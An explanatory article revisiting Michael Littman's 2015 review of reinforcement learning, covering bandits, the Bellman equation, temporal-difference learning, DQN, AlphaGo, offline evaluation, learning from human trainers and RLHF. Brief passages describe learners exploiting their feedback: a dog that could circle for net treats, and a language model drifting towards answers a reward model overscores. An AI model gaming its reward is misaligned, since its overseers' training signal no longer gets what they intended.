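# Michael Littman's 2015 Nature review of reinforcement learning, and how it reads now

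## How the 2015 review explained reinforcement learning to scientists

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns which actions bring the most reward over time. It learns from the numerical scores it receives over many attempts, without being shown correct answers to copy. The idea came from psychologists' experiments on how animals learn from rewards and punishments, and from a mathematical theory of decisions developed in the 1950s.

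*Reinforcement learning improves behaviour from evaluative feedback* (2015) is a seven-page review by Michael Littman that introduced reinforcement learning to scientists of every field. Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, had worked on the subject since his doctorate there in the 1990s. Nature published the review on 28 May 2015 in a collection called "Machine intelligence". The contents list for *Nature, Volume 521* in dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, places it directly after "Deep learning", a review of neural networks with many layers by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The issue's cover featured a robot that adapts to injury by trial and error, and advertised a comment on the ethics of artificial intelligence under the words "living with robots" (Nature, 2015).

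Littman had surveyed the field once before, in *Reinforcement Learning* (1996), which he wrote with his doctoral adviser Leslie Kaelbling and with Andrew Moore for "researchers familiar with machine learning". That survey opens with sets of states and actions and moves quickly to proofs of convergence. A biologist or an economist reading Nature could not start there. For them, Littman repeated in the 2015 review a description of reinforcement learning as "the artificial intelligence problem in a microcosm", since the learner has to act on its own to reach its goals. He then sorted learning problems by the kind of feedback the learner gets.

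### Three contrasts in feedback

The example is a restaurant host who must choose a table for each party. If a manager names the right table after every decision, the host is getting supervised feedback. With evaluative feedback, the host learns only how well the chosen table worked out, perhaps from the tip, and not whether another table would have been better.

Feedback can also be exhaustive or sampled. With exhaustive feedback, a host has already seated every kind of party in every state of the dining room and can look up what worked. A real host gets sampled feedback from only some of the possible evenings and must generalize to the rest. The last contrast is between one-shot and sequential feedback. Seating a couple at the only large table looks like a success at six o'clock, but it looks like a mistake when a party of eight walks in at seven. If the evening's score depends on the whole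 sequence of seatings, the host has to work out how much credit or blame each one deserves.

Three contrasts with two sides each make eight combinations, and Littman has names for five.

| Feedback on the action | Situations met | Decisions | Name of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Exhaustive | One-shot | (none) |
| Supervised | Sampled | One-shot | Supervised learning |
| Supervised | Exhaustive | Sequential | (none) |
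| Supervised | Sampled | Sequential | (none) |
| Evaluative | Exhaustive | One-shot | Bandit |
| Evaluative | Sampled | One-shot | Contextual bandit |
| Evaluative | Exhaustive | Sequential | Tabular reinforcement learning |
| Evaluative | Sampled | Sequential | Full reinforcement learning |

In this scheme, ordinary supervised learning, such as recognizing faces from labelled photographs, adds one difficulty to memorizing, the need to generalize. Full reinforcement learning has all three difficulties at once. A "tabular" learner can keep a table with an entry for every action in every situation, which is possible for noughts and crosses but hopeless for Go. The scheme leaves out one large family of methods because they use no feedback on actions. The Gureckis Lab's teaching notes on reinforcement learning put clustering in that family, along with training language models to predict the next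 word.

### Evaluative feedback and the value of trying things

A bandit problem is difficult even though it has only one situation and no lasting consequences. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a gambling machine. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a room with several such machines, each paying out with its own unknown probability, and a player with a fixed number of pulls. The player learns about a machine only by pulling its arm, so each pull is a way both to win money and to gather information, and these two purposes can conflict.

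Always choosing the machine with the best record so far does not work. Say the player tries two machines once each, and by bad luck the better one pays nothing while the worse one pays. The better machine now has an average of zero and the other will always have an average above zero, so the player never goes back. Occasionally choosing at random fixes this, but it is a crude fix because the player picks a hopeless machine as often as a promising one.

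Littman explains a more economical method, the upper confidence bound, with the case of a website that has to pick a page layout. From the clicks so far, the site estimates how often visitors click on a given layout and how far wrong that estimate could be. It then ranks layouts by the top of the range. A layout with an estimated click rate of 5%, plus or minus 10%, scores 15%. (The bottom of that range is below zero, which no click rate can be, but the rule uses only the top.)

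Suppose the site also has an older layout with a longer record, estimated at 8% plus or minus 3%, which gives it a score of 11%. The new layout scores higher, so the site shows it even though the old layout has the better estimate. If the new layout really is good, its estimate rises and the site keeps it. If it isn't, its score falls as more visits shrink its margin. The margin is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so if the new layout's estimate stays at 5% and the old layout's score stays at 11%, the new layout loses its lead once its total showings reach a little under three times their current number. The site then returns to the old layout, having found out that it is better at only a modest loss.

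An option can thus score high either because it has done well or because it has rarely been tried, and the rule treats both cases alike. Kaelbling and colleagues had described a similar rule, called interval estimation, in 1996. They reported that it did very well in trials but classed it as ad hoc, meaning that it lacked a formal justification. They also foresaw a problem when the site knows something about each visitor. The site can run a separate bandit for each type of visitor if there are only a few types, but with millions it must generalize from one visitor to another. This makes the problem a contextual bandit, and in 1996 nobody knew how to extend the theoretical guarantees to it.

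### Sequential feedback and the Bellman equation

A Markov decision process is the standard way to describe a problem in which decisions affect later situations. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor that makes distant rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the current state and action determine those probabilities, regardless of what happened before. For the restaurant, a state might list the occupied tables and the people waiting. If the time that diners have already spent at a table affects when they leave, an accurate model has to include that time in the state too.

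The goal is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that collects as much discounted reward as possible. The Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman, describes what the best policy can achieve:

Q∗(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max Q∗(s′,a′)

On the left, Q∗(s,a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. R(s,a) is the immediate reward. The sum Σ runs over all possible next states s′, weighting each by its probability, P(s′|s,a). The term max Q∗(s′,a′) is the value of the best action a′ in that next state. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, reduces the weight given to future rewards.

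An example with invented numbers shows how this works. A couple arrives when the only free table is the large one. Seating them there brings a reward of 2, and seating them at the bar brings 1. The next arrival is equally likely to be a party of eight or another couple. If the large table is taken, the party of eight leaves, for a reward of 0, while a second couple sits at the bar, for 1. If the large table is free, the party of eight brings 8 and a second couple brings 2. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, seating the first couple at the large table is worth 2 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1) = 2.45, and seating them at the bar is worth 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2) = 5.5. The host should therefore seat them at the bar, even though the immediate reward is smaller.

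The choice of discount factor, γ, partly determines what the learner is to achieve. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, three routes lead out of a starting state: a short one to a reward of 2 per step, a longer one to 10 per step, and the longest to 11 per step. With γ at 0.9, the discounted totals are 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the learner should take the second route. With γ at 0.2, it should take the short one.

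Q∗ appears on both sides of the equation, but it can still be solved for, because there is one such equation for each pair of state and action, and together they have exactly one solution. A computer can find it by starting from any guess, calculating the right-hand side, using the results as the new guess, and repeating until the values barely change.

That procedure needs the rewards and probabilities, which a learner usually doesn't know at the start. In model-based learning, it estimates them from experience and then solves the equation. In model-free learning, it adjusts its estimates of Q directly after each action. Q-learning, the best-known model-free method, moves the old estimate for an action slightly towards the sum of the reward just received and the discounted value of the best next action. The estimates approach the right values if the learner keeps trying every action in every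 state and gradually makes smaller corrections. A model lets the learner recalculate all its values when one fact changes. A model-free learner does less computing per step, but must experience the consequences of a change before its estimates reflect it.

The same comparison shows which move to blame for a loss, which Littman illustrates with noughts and crosses. A position's value V is 1 if it leads to a win, 0 if it leads to a draw and −1 if it leads to a loss. Suppose a lost game passes through positions A, B, C, D and E, where A has the value 0 and the rest have the value −1. The temporal difference error is the value of the new position minus the value of the old, V(x′) − V(x). From A to B it is −1 − 0 = −1. From B to C it is −1 − (−1) = 0, and it stays at 0 to the end. The blunder was therefore the move from A to B, even though the loss came several moves later, and a player would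 be wrong to blame the last move or all the moves equally.

This assumes the values are known, but the method also has to learn them. The general form of the error, r + γV(x′) − V(x), also includes any reward along the way and discounts the next value. In this example, every value starts at 0, each update corrects a value by half its error, and the loss counts as −1 on leaving E. The first lost game changes only E, to −0.5. In a second identical game, D moves to −0.25 and E to −0.75. The effect of the loss spreads back only one position per game, which is slow. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a variant that spreads each error over several earlier states at once.

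The value of A is 0 because good play from A would save a draw. But the simple method learns what positions are worth under the learner's own habits, so a player who always moved from A to B would eventually value A at −1 too, and the error that signals a bad move would disappear. The learner has to try other moves from A to discover that it could have drawn. Q-learning partly avoids this problem by always comparing with the best next action, but it also needs to have tried that action.

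### Sampled feedback and knowing what one knows

Exploring is manageable when the learner can count how often it has been in each state. With sampled feedback, most states are new, so their counts are zero and don't help. The learner needs to recognize which new situations it can safely judge from old ones. "Knows what it knows" learning, a framework Littman had helped devise, makes this a formal requirement. For each question, the learner must either answer correctly or output "I don't know", after which it sees the true answer.

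The review's example is a number-guessing game. An unknown whole number k determines a function f, where f(x) is yes if k divides x and no otherwise. The learner sees that f(6) is yes, so k must be 1, 2, 3 or 6. It then sees that f(20) is no. Since 1 and 2 both divide 20, k must be 3 or 6.

The learner still does not know whether k is 3 or 6, but it can answer many questions. Both candidates divide 12, so f(12) is yes, and neither divides 7, so f(7) is no. The learner must output "I don't know" only for a number such as 9, which 3 divides and 6 does not, and the correct answer then identifies k. Each answer that follows an "I don't know" eliminates at least one candidate, so a learner that starts with N candidates needs to say "I don't know" at most N − 1 times. This assumes that the true rule is on the list and that the answers contain no errors, and the limit is weak when the list is long.

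Machine learning theorists had more often studied learners that are trained without penalty for mistakes and then tested. Kaelbling and colleagues had already called this view inappropriate for an agent that operates for a long time in a complex environment, because its mistakes count while it is learning. A learner that can identify what it does not know can address this problem by giving unknown situations a high provisional value, as the website does with a layout it has rarely shown. The Bellman equation then carries that value back to earlier states, so the learner will take several unrewarding steps to reach a state where it can learn something new. This combines the ideas from the website, board game and guessing game examples into one method for full reinforcement learning, at least on problems small or regular enough for the learner to keep track of the candidates.

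### Habits, goals and dopamine

The last connection the review draws, between these algorithms and psychology and the brain, would have been the most familiar to many of Nature's readers. Psychologists distinguish habitual choice, which is automatic and slow to change, from goal-directed choice, which takes effort and responds at once to new facts. A driver who turns into the usual road after hearing that it is closed is acting from habit. Model-free learning resembles habit because a stored value changes only through further experience, while model-based learning resembles goal-directed choice because a driver with a map can find a new route as soon as a road is crossed off. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports broad agreement that people show both kinds of behaviour, but growing evidence that the two kinds of algorithm do not divide up the underlying mental processes correctly.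 For example, working memory can produce behaviour that looks like reinforcement learning but isn't.

The link to dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, is more exact. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts how Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported in 1997 that between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons recorded in macaques behaved much like a temporal difference error. For example, without discounting, an unpredicted reward of 1 gives an error of 1. Once a cue has come to predict that reward, the cue gives an error of 1, because the expected value jumps from 0 to 1. The reward that follows then gives 1 − 1 = 0, and a missing reward gives 0 − 1 = −1. The neurons likewise fired more for the unpredicted reward and for the cue, kept their usual rate for the expected reward, and fell below that rate when the reward failed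 to come.

Researchers have since replicated that pattern many times, but they disagree about what it means. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) stimulated one type of neuron in untrained mice and found that dopamine neurons responded with something close to the temporal difference of the input, which favours the classical account. But in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) found that mice with ten minutes between trials learned a cue in about 9 trials, while mice with one minute between trials took about 94. The total time was about the same, which the standard algorithm does not predict. Vijay Namboodiri, who worked on the second study, told Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, that the circuit findings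 do not "totally rule out" a rival model. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field will either substantially improve the temporal difference account or abandon it.

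## What deep reinforcement learning did to the review's technical problems

The guarantee that Q-learning finds the right values assumes a table with an entry for every action in every state, which would be impossibly large for Go or a video game. A learner for those tasks has to compute its values from a limited number of parameters. Littman wrote his review just as researchers were getting neural networks to do this.

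### Values that run away

When a learner stores values in a neural network instead of a table, correcting one state's value also changes the values of other states, including the one it used to compute the correction.

A small example shows how value estimates can diverge. State A always leads to state B and every reward is 0, so both values should be 0. The learner has one parameter, w, and estimates A at w and B at 2w. With w at 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the temporal difference error at A is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. Correcting A by a tenth of the error raises w to 1.08, but it also raises B to 2.16, so the next error at A grows to 0.864. Each correction multiplies w by 1.08, and after 100 of them w is above 2,000.

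Correcting B as well would stop this. If the episode ends after B, one correction there reduces w from 1.08 to 0.648. The values grow without limit only if the learner corrects A at least seven times for each correction of B. Data this lopsided can arise in off-policy learning, where the learner learns from experience that a different policy produced.

The "deadly triad" is researchers' name for the combination of (1) approximate values, (2) estimates learned from other estimates, and (3) off-policy data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this combination can cause divergence even in small problems without a deep network. Giving up off-policy data does not fully solve the problem. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how a network that chooses its own next experience can get stuck in a loop that reinforces its errors.

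The ordinary update moves an estimate towards a target and ignores the fact that the target moves too. Littman put his hope in gradient temporal difference methods, which Richard Sutton and colleagues had introduced in 2009. These methods use gradient descent to reduce a measure of error called the projected Bellman error. To calculate it, the learner applies the Bellman equation to its current values to get new ones. It usually cannot represent the new values exactly, so it finds the closest values it can represent. The projected Bellman error is the distance between those and the current values.

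In the example, if the data contain only A, the closest set has w at 1.8 when w is now 1. The ordinary method moves w towards 1.8, away from the right answer. A gradient method shrinks the gap between the current w and the closest set's w. That gap is always 0.8 times the current w, so the method has to bring w down to 0. The downhill direction depends on the average error at each state, but a single experience gives only one noisy sample of that error, so the learner also trains a second set of parameters to estimate the average.

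The deep Q-network (DQN), the system that made deep reinforcement learning famous, did without all this. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described it in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, which Nature published in February 2015, three months before the review. DQN used ordinary Q-learning with two safeguards. Experience replay stores past experiences and trains the network on random samples of them, so that it does not learn from a long run of nearly identical screens. A target network, an older copy of the network that is updated only occasionally, supplies the training targets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the target network turns the task into a sequence of supervised learning problems, each with almost fixed targets. In *From Pixels to Actions*, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported that performance deteriorated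 severely without replay.

Neither safeguard removes the cause of the trouble. Replay even adds off-policy data, because old experience comes from older policies. In the example with A alone, a frozen copy would hold the target at 1.8 until w reached it, then at 3.24, and so on upwards. A proof that DQN converges therefore needs conditions beyond the frozen copy. Theorists have since proved that some versions converge. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such proof, for a version that refreshes its store of experience at each outer step and then holds the store and the target network fixed while the main network trains.

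Gradient methods were rarely used with deep networks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces*, Elelimy, Daley and colleagues (2025) added one to PPO, a widely used algorithm that trains a policy and a value function together. Over 30 runs on each of four simulated robot tasks, the new version clearly beat ordinary PPO on two and matched it on the others. A second algorithm, which learns from each experience as it arrives and stores none, beat an earlier method of that type on all five games in a simplified Atari set. The comparison somewhat favored the new algorithms, because the researchers tuned them for these tasks but ran PPO and the earlier method at recommended settings.

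Nobody had proved that the best-performing variant converges with a nonlinear network, so it also lacked the guarantee that had made gradient methods attractive. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) has since analyzed the convergence of a closely related variant, but only for a two-layer network.

In *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Elelimy and White wrote that most deep reinforcement learning algorithms still use the ordinary update. Their work revives another old idea, the eligibility trace, which records how much each parameter contributed to recent predictions so that one error can be used to correct all of those predictions. Researchers had long believed that traces did not work with neural networks. Elelimy and White found that one source of difficulty is that popular training methods keep changing each parameter's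 step size, and applying the current step size to the whole trace gives the wrong total correction. With a step-size rule that avoids this, their algorithms equalled or beat PPO in most of the simulated robot tasks without storing past experience. Researchers are thus working again on the methods Littman favoured, while common practice still relies on safeguards like DQN's.

### An evaluation function for Go

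Game programs traditionally look several moves ahead and score the positions they reach with an evaluation function, an estimate of who is winning. Counting the pieces is a useful start in chess, but in Go all the stones are alike and their worth depends on patterns across the whole board, so good evaluation functions were hard to find, as Littman noted. Go also has far more possible sequences of moves, roughly 10³⁶⁰ compared with 10¹²³ in chess. These pairs of figures follow from estimates in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which gives chess about 35 legal moves per position over a game of 80 moves, and Go about 250 over 150.

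Monte Carlo tree search does not need an evaluation function. The program plays many quick games from the current position to the end, choosing moves partly at random, and uses the average result as the position's value. It also records the early moves in these games, and in later games it favours moves that have done well or that it has rarely tried, much as the website in the review chooses between page layouts. By 2015 the best Go programs all worked this way and played like strong amateurs.

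Less than five months after the review appeared, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat a professional Go player. Its designers first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from games between strong human players. The network predicted the expert's move 57% of the time, against 44% for the best earlier system. They then improved a copy of this network by reinforcement learning in games against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

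The evaluation function came last. The designers first trained a value network to predict the winner from positions in complete human games, but it memorized the games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share one result, so 200 positions from one game provide little more information than a few. The team then generated 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the program played against itself, and the errors were 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones. This was a very pure case of the problem of sampled feedback, and better sampling solved it. The value network also avoided the runaway values described above, because it learned from the final results of games and never from its own estimates.

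During a game, AlphaGo follows the move with the highest sum of average value so far and a bonus at each position in its search. The bonus is proportional to the policy network's probability for the move, divided by one plus the number of times the search has tried that move. When the search reaches a new position, the program averages the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played from there to the end. After many passes, it plays the move it has tried most. The original policy network, trained only on human moves, worked better here than the stronger copy. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a wider range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

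AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. A version that used the value network without quick games was already better than all of those programs, which directly answered the doubt about evaluation functions, though combining the two was stronger still. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none, and in March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Deep reinforcement learning plainly solved this problem, alone among the four.

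### Atari and the measurement of progress

Littman praised the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games from the 1970s and 1980s, as a common test for learning algorithms. He left open whether the new deep methods would become standard. By then, DQN had learned to play 49 of the games from the screen and the score, using one network design and one set of parameters. It did better than earlier learning methods on 43 of them.

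Mnih and colleagues counted a program as human-level on a game if its gain over random play was at least 75% of a professional games tester's gain. If random play scores 200 points and the tester 1,200, a program needs 950. DQN reached human level on 29 games, a little more than half of those tested. In *Agent57* (2020), Adrià Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues at DeepMind presented the first system to beat the human baseline on all 57 games in the usual set.

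Deep methods became standard and scores kept rising, but it was often unclear why. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Peter Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times on the same task, changing only the random numbers. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the averages differed enough to look like results from two different algorithms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues showed that researchers commonly compared Atari systems on a handful of runs, and that chance could explain some of the reported differences.

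More runs would fix only part of this. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, lists choices that change the results but that papers seldom discuss. For example, two popular software libraries end a training episode when the player loses a life, and two others don't. Most systems also treat a reward of 1,000 points as if it were 1. Researchers train them to maximize discounted reward but score them on the undiscounted total. Castro found that the choice of games can change even the ranking of DQN and one of its best-known successors.

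Castro, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks that the field has rewarded high scores and neglected understanding, and that applying reinforcement learning to a real problem still usually takes a team of experts. He would keep the Atari games, which many researchers now regard as used up, to study why algorithms behave as they do.

### Testing a learner on old data

Researchers can compare two face recognition programs on the same stored photographs because the right answers are stored with them. They cannot do this with evaluative feedback, because a website's log can record that a visitor saw layout A and did not click, but not what the visitor would have done with layout B.

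Littman described a partial remedy that Lihong Li and colleagues had worked out in 2011 for recommending news articles. The site first shows layouts at random and logs each visitor, the layout and whether the visitor clicked. For each logged visitor, the researcher then checks which layout the algorithm under test would have shown. If that layout matches the log, the round counts and the algorithm learns from the outcome; otherwise the researcher discards the round. Because the logged choices were random, the remaining rounds are a fair sample of what would have happened if the algorithm had run the site.

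This method discards much of the data. With two layouts, the algorithm keeps about half the rounds, and with 20 layouts, about one in 20. Sequential decisions make the loss much worse, because after the first disagreement the log no longer shows the situations the algorithm would have encountered. The algorithm's choices therefore have to match the whole logged sequence. For ten choices between two options, the chance of that is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so a log of a million such sequences would leave fewer than a thousand. Littman concluded that there was "no solid solution" for this case.

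Other methods discard less data. One weights each logged outcome by the new policy's probability of taking the logged action, divided by the probability under the policy that produced the log. In the ten-step case, each of the rare matching sequences gets a weight of 1,024, so a few lucky ones can determine the estimate. Another method trains a model to predict the rewards missing from the log, so its accuracy depends on the model's. A third combines the two and is right on average if either part is correct. Researchers who train new policies from logs often add pessimism by deliberately using low estimates, according to *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

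Littman's verdict still holds in 2026, and it also applies to some one-shot decisions. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) uses the 2011 method to compare learning curves, but the researchers trust only the curves' shape and order, not their height, because so few rounds survive. In online advertising, *Beyond IPS* (2026) identifies an error that arises when a new policy would show advertisements in situations the log does not cover, and that more logged data does not reduce. The paper recommends measuring how often this would happen and, if it would happen often, testing the policy on real users.

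### Littman's assessment in 2026

In an interview with Scallan (2026), *From teaching machines to teaching people*, Littman said neural networks have made the old problems "more solved in a practical sense" but no better understood. The history of DQN and Castro's complaints about benchmarks support this view. Littman also finds the amount of data these systems need "exhausting", and says they must see almost every possibility before they decide reasonably. Sutton, a pioneer of the field, likewise called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*), though he was announcing a company that intends to replace them.

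Littman's complaint about data is too sweeping for Atari games. The standard Atari training run was 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play, but Castro notes that by 2023 a system had reached superhuman performance after less than two hours of play. However, an Atari game is a small environment that a program can restart at will, and Littman worries mainly about the physical world. He thinks a robot that can find its way around someone's house is still far off, because gathering experience with a warehouse full of robots is too slow and there are too many special cases.

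Driverless cars challenge this view, because city streets are also full of special cases. Waymo runs a paid driverless taxi service in several American cities, and in the company's own analyses its cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This shows that a machine can cope with a great deal of variety in one kind of task, though not how much reinforcement learning contributed. A household robot would have to cope with that much variety across many different tasks.

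## From human teachers to the training of language models

In the examples so far, the reward came from the rules of a game, a visitor's click or a diner's tip. It can also come from a person who watches the learner and judges what it does. Littman's 2015 review mentioned this in one sentence, citing earlier work on machines that learn from human trainers. Seven years later, OpenAI was using people's judgements to train language models to follow instructions.

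### A trainer with two keys

The most important of those earlier works is *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), which introduced TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". A trainer watches a program play and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The program learns to predict how the trainer would score each action in each situation, and takes the action with the highest predicted score. It doesn't learn when the trainer presses neither key, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

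Unlike Q-learning, TAMER does not add up future rewards. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer considers an action's long-term effects before judging it. A trainer who sees a Tetris piece leave a hole can disapprove at once, while the game's score may not suffer until many pieces later. Because the trainer assigns the credit, the program can treat each decision as one-shot, which in the review's scheme turns full reinforcement learning into a contextual bandit.

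Some credit assignment is still needed when the task moves faster than people can react. In a simulation of a car that must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the program acted about every 0.15 seconds, so Knox and Stone spread each signal over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. The program needed no random exploration in either task, because a trainer who keeps disapproving of an action lowers that action's predicted score until the program tries another.

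Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris. By the third game, it cleared an average of about 66 lines per game, while the other learning methods in the comparison cleared between zero and five. The best of those methods eventually cleared more than 580,000 lines per game, far more than TAMER ever did, but it needed 3,000 games to get there.

### What people mean by praise

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the learner improves, but they did not test this. MacGlashan, Ho, Littman and colleagues tested it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal as fast as possible without crossing certain squares. Each person watched three walks. In the first two, some people saw the dog walk straight through the forbidden squares, some saw it avoid them but take a detour,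 and some saw it take the best route. In the third, everyone saw the dog take the same detour.

People scored each step from −50 to 50. The first step of the third walk got an average of +9.8 if the dog had behaved worse before, −18.3 if it had behaved the same, and −10.8 if it had behaved better. An ordinary reward function can't represent this dependence on past behavior, because it gives the same action in the same situation the same number whatever the learner's habits are.

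MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that feedback resembles an advantage, which is the value of an action minus the value of what the learner currently does:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

In the earlier restaurant example, seating the couple at the bar was worth 5.5 and seating them at the large table was worth 2.45. If the host always uses the large table, the bar has an advantage of 5.5 − 2.45 = 3.05. If the host picks each half the time, V is 3.975 and the bar's advantage is about 1.5. If the host always picks the bar, its advantage is 0. Praise based on the advantage therefore fades as the learner improves, and professional animal trainers are also taught to give praise this way.

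The experiment supports this only in part. A dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of 0, yet people punished it, and their scores for it were not statistically significantly different from their scores for the dog that got worse. They may have been annoyed that two rounds of feedback had changed nothing. The experiment is clear evidence that feedback depends on the learner's past behaviour, but weaker evidence that an advantage is the right formula for it.

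The difference matters for the choice of algorithm. Suppose heavy praise has led TAMER to predict a score of 10 for standing still. If the trainer then gives a mild +1, the prediction falls, and another action may end up with a higher predicted score. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect on a real robot, which stopped standing still because they had rewarded it for standing still. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the feedback directly as an advantage, so any positive signal makes the action more likely. With COACH, one of the researchers taught the robot five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned only the three simplest. Unlike a typical user, this trainer knew the algorithm, so the result is weak evidence of how well COACH would work for the public.

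Ho, Cushman and colleagues, again including Littman, asked a related question in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019). Participants had to teach dogs to follow a path into a house and stay out of the garden. They scored each of the 24 possible single steps on a small grid, using a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1).

A dog that only wanted treats could have exploited most of these trainers. Walking up the path, down through the garden and back to the start earned a net reward of +1.2 on average, because praise for the correct steps outweighed punishment for the wrong ones, so the dog would keep circling and never enter the house. Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback with at least one profitable loop, even by their own judgement of which mixtures of treats and punishments a dog would accept.

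Ho and colleagues concluded that people use rewards and punishments to tell the learner what is right, and expect it to interpret them that way. This bias persisted in later experiments in which people trained programs that actually learned from the feedback. But people differed in which steps they rewarded. About as many rewarded any step onto the path, even a step backwards, as rewarded only the correct steps, so a learner that treats praise as a message still has to work out what the trainer means.

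### From comparisons to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) avoids part of this difficulty by asking people to compare two pieces of behaviour instead of grading one, so they no longer have to decide how much praise a half-good attempt deserves given the learner's current stage.

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a program at work. People chose the better clip, and a neural network called the reward model learned to give each step a reward so that the preferred clip tended to have the higher total. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then maximized the predicted rewards while people kept comparing new clips. With about 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in simulated robot tasks.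 Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which nobody had written a reward function, using about 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour.

Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the approach to GPT-3, a language model that had learned to predict the next word of text, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They worked in three steps:

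1. Hired labellers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some of which came from users, and the model learned to imitate these answers.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, people ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons. A reward model learned from these to predict which answers people would prefer.
3. The language model wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and PPO, the algorithm described earlier, adjusted the language model to score higher.

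People preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original with 175 billion.

The reward model rests on a formula for the probability that a person prefers the first of two answers, where r1 and r2 are their scores:

P(first preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r1 − r2)))

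With scores of 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first answer is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same result, because only the difference between scores matters. If the person prefers the first answer, training moves the two scores apart by an amount proportional to 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If the person prefers the second, training moves them towards each other by an amount proportional to 0.73, which is larger because the model gave this choice a lower probability. Some prediction error is unavoidable because labellers disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

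The last step does not simply maximize the score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give the usual objective as

expected reward − τ × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. τ sets how much this distance counts. Without this term, the language model may drift towards strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

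The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose there are two possible answers, with scores of 2 and 1, and the starting model gives the better one 10% of the time. The best policy gives it 23% of the time when τ is 1 and 94% of the time when τ is 0.2. With no penalty, the best policy always gives the better answer.

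One can also work backwards from the probabilities to the difference between the two scores. With τ at 1, the better answer's probability rose from 0.10 to 0.232 and the other's fell from 0.90 to 0.768. The logarithm of 0.232/0.10 minus the logarithm of 0.768/0.90 is 1, which is that difference. Direct preference optimization, a method from 2023, uses this fact to do without a reward model. It adjusts the language model until the scores implied by its own probabilities fit people's comparisons. The language model learns from a fixed set of comparisons and never has to try out new answers, which makes the method much simpler but also means it is hardly reinforcement learning any more.

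### RLHF in the review's scheme

In the usual form of RLHF, the prompt is the situation, the whole answer is the action, and the reward model gives the answer one score. The answer does not affect which prompt comes next. This makes the problem a contextual bandit. Liu and colleagues describe many RLHF methods this way, and Ouyang and colleagues called their own set-up a bandit. The contextual bandit is a simplification, because in a real conversation an answer affects what the user asks next. With this set-up, reinforcement learning entered everyday use through chatbots largely without the sequential feedback that the Bellman equation was designed for.

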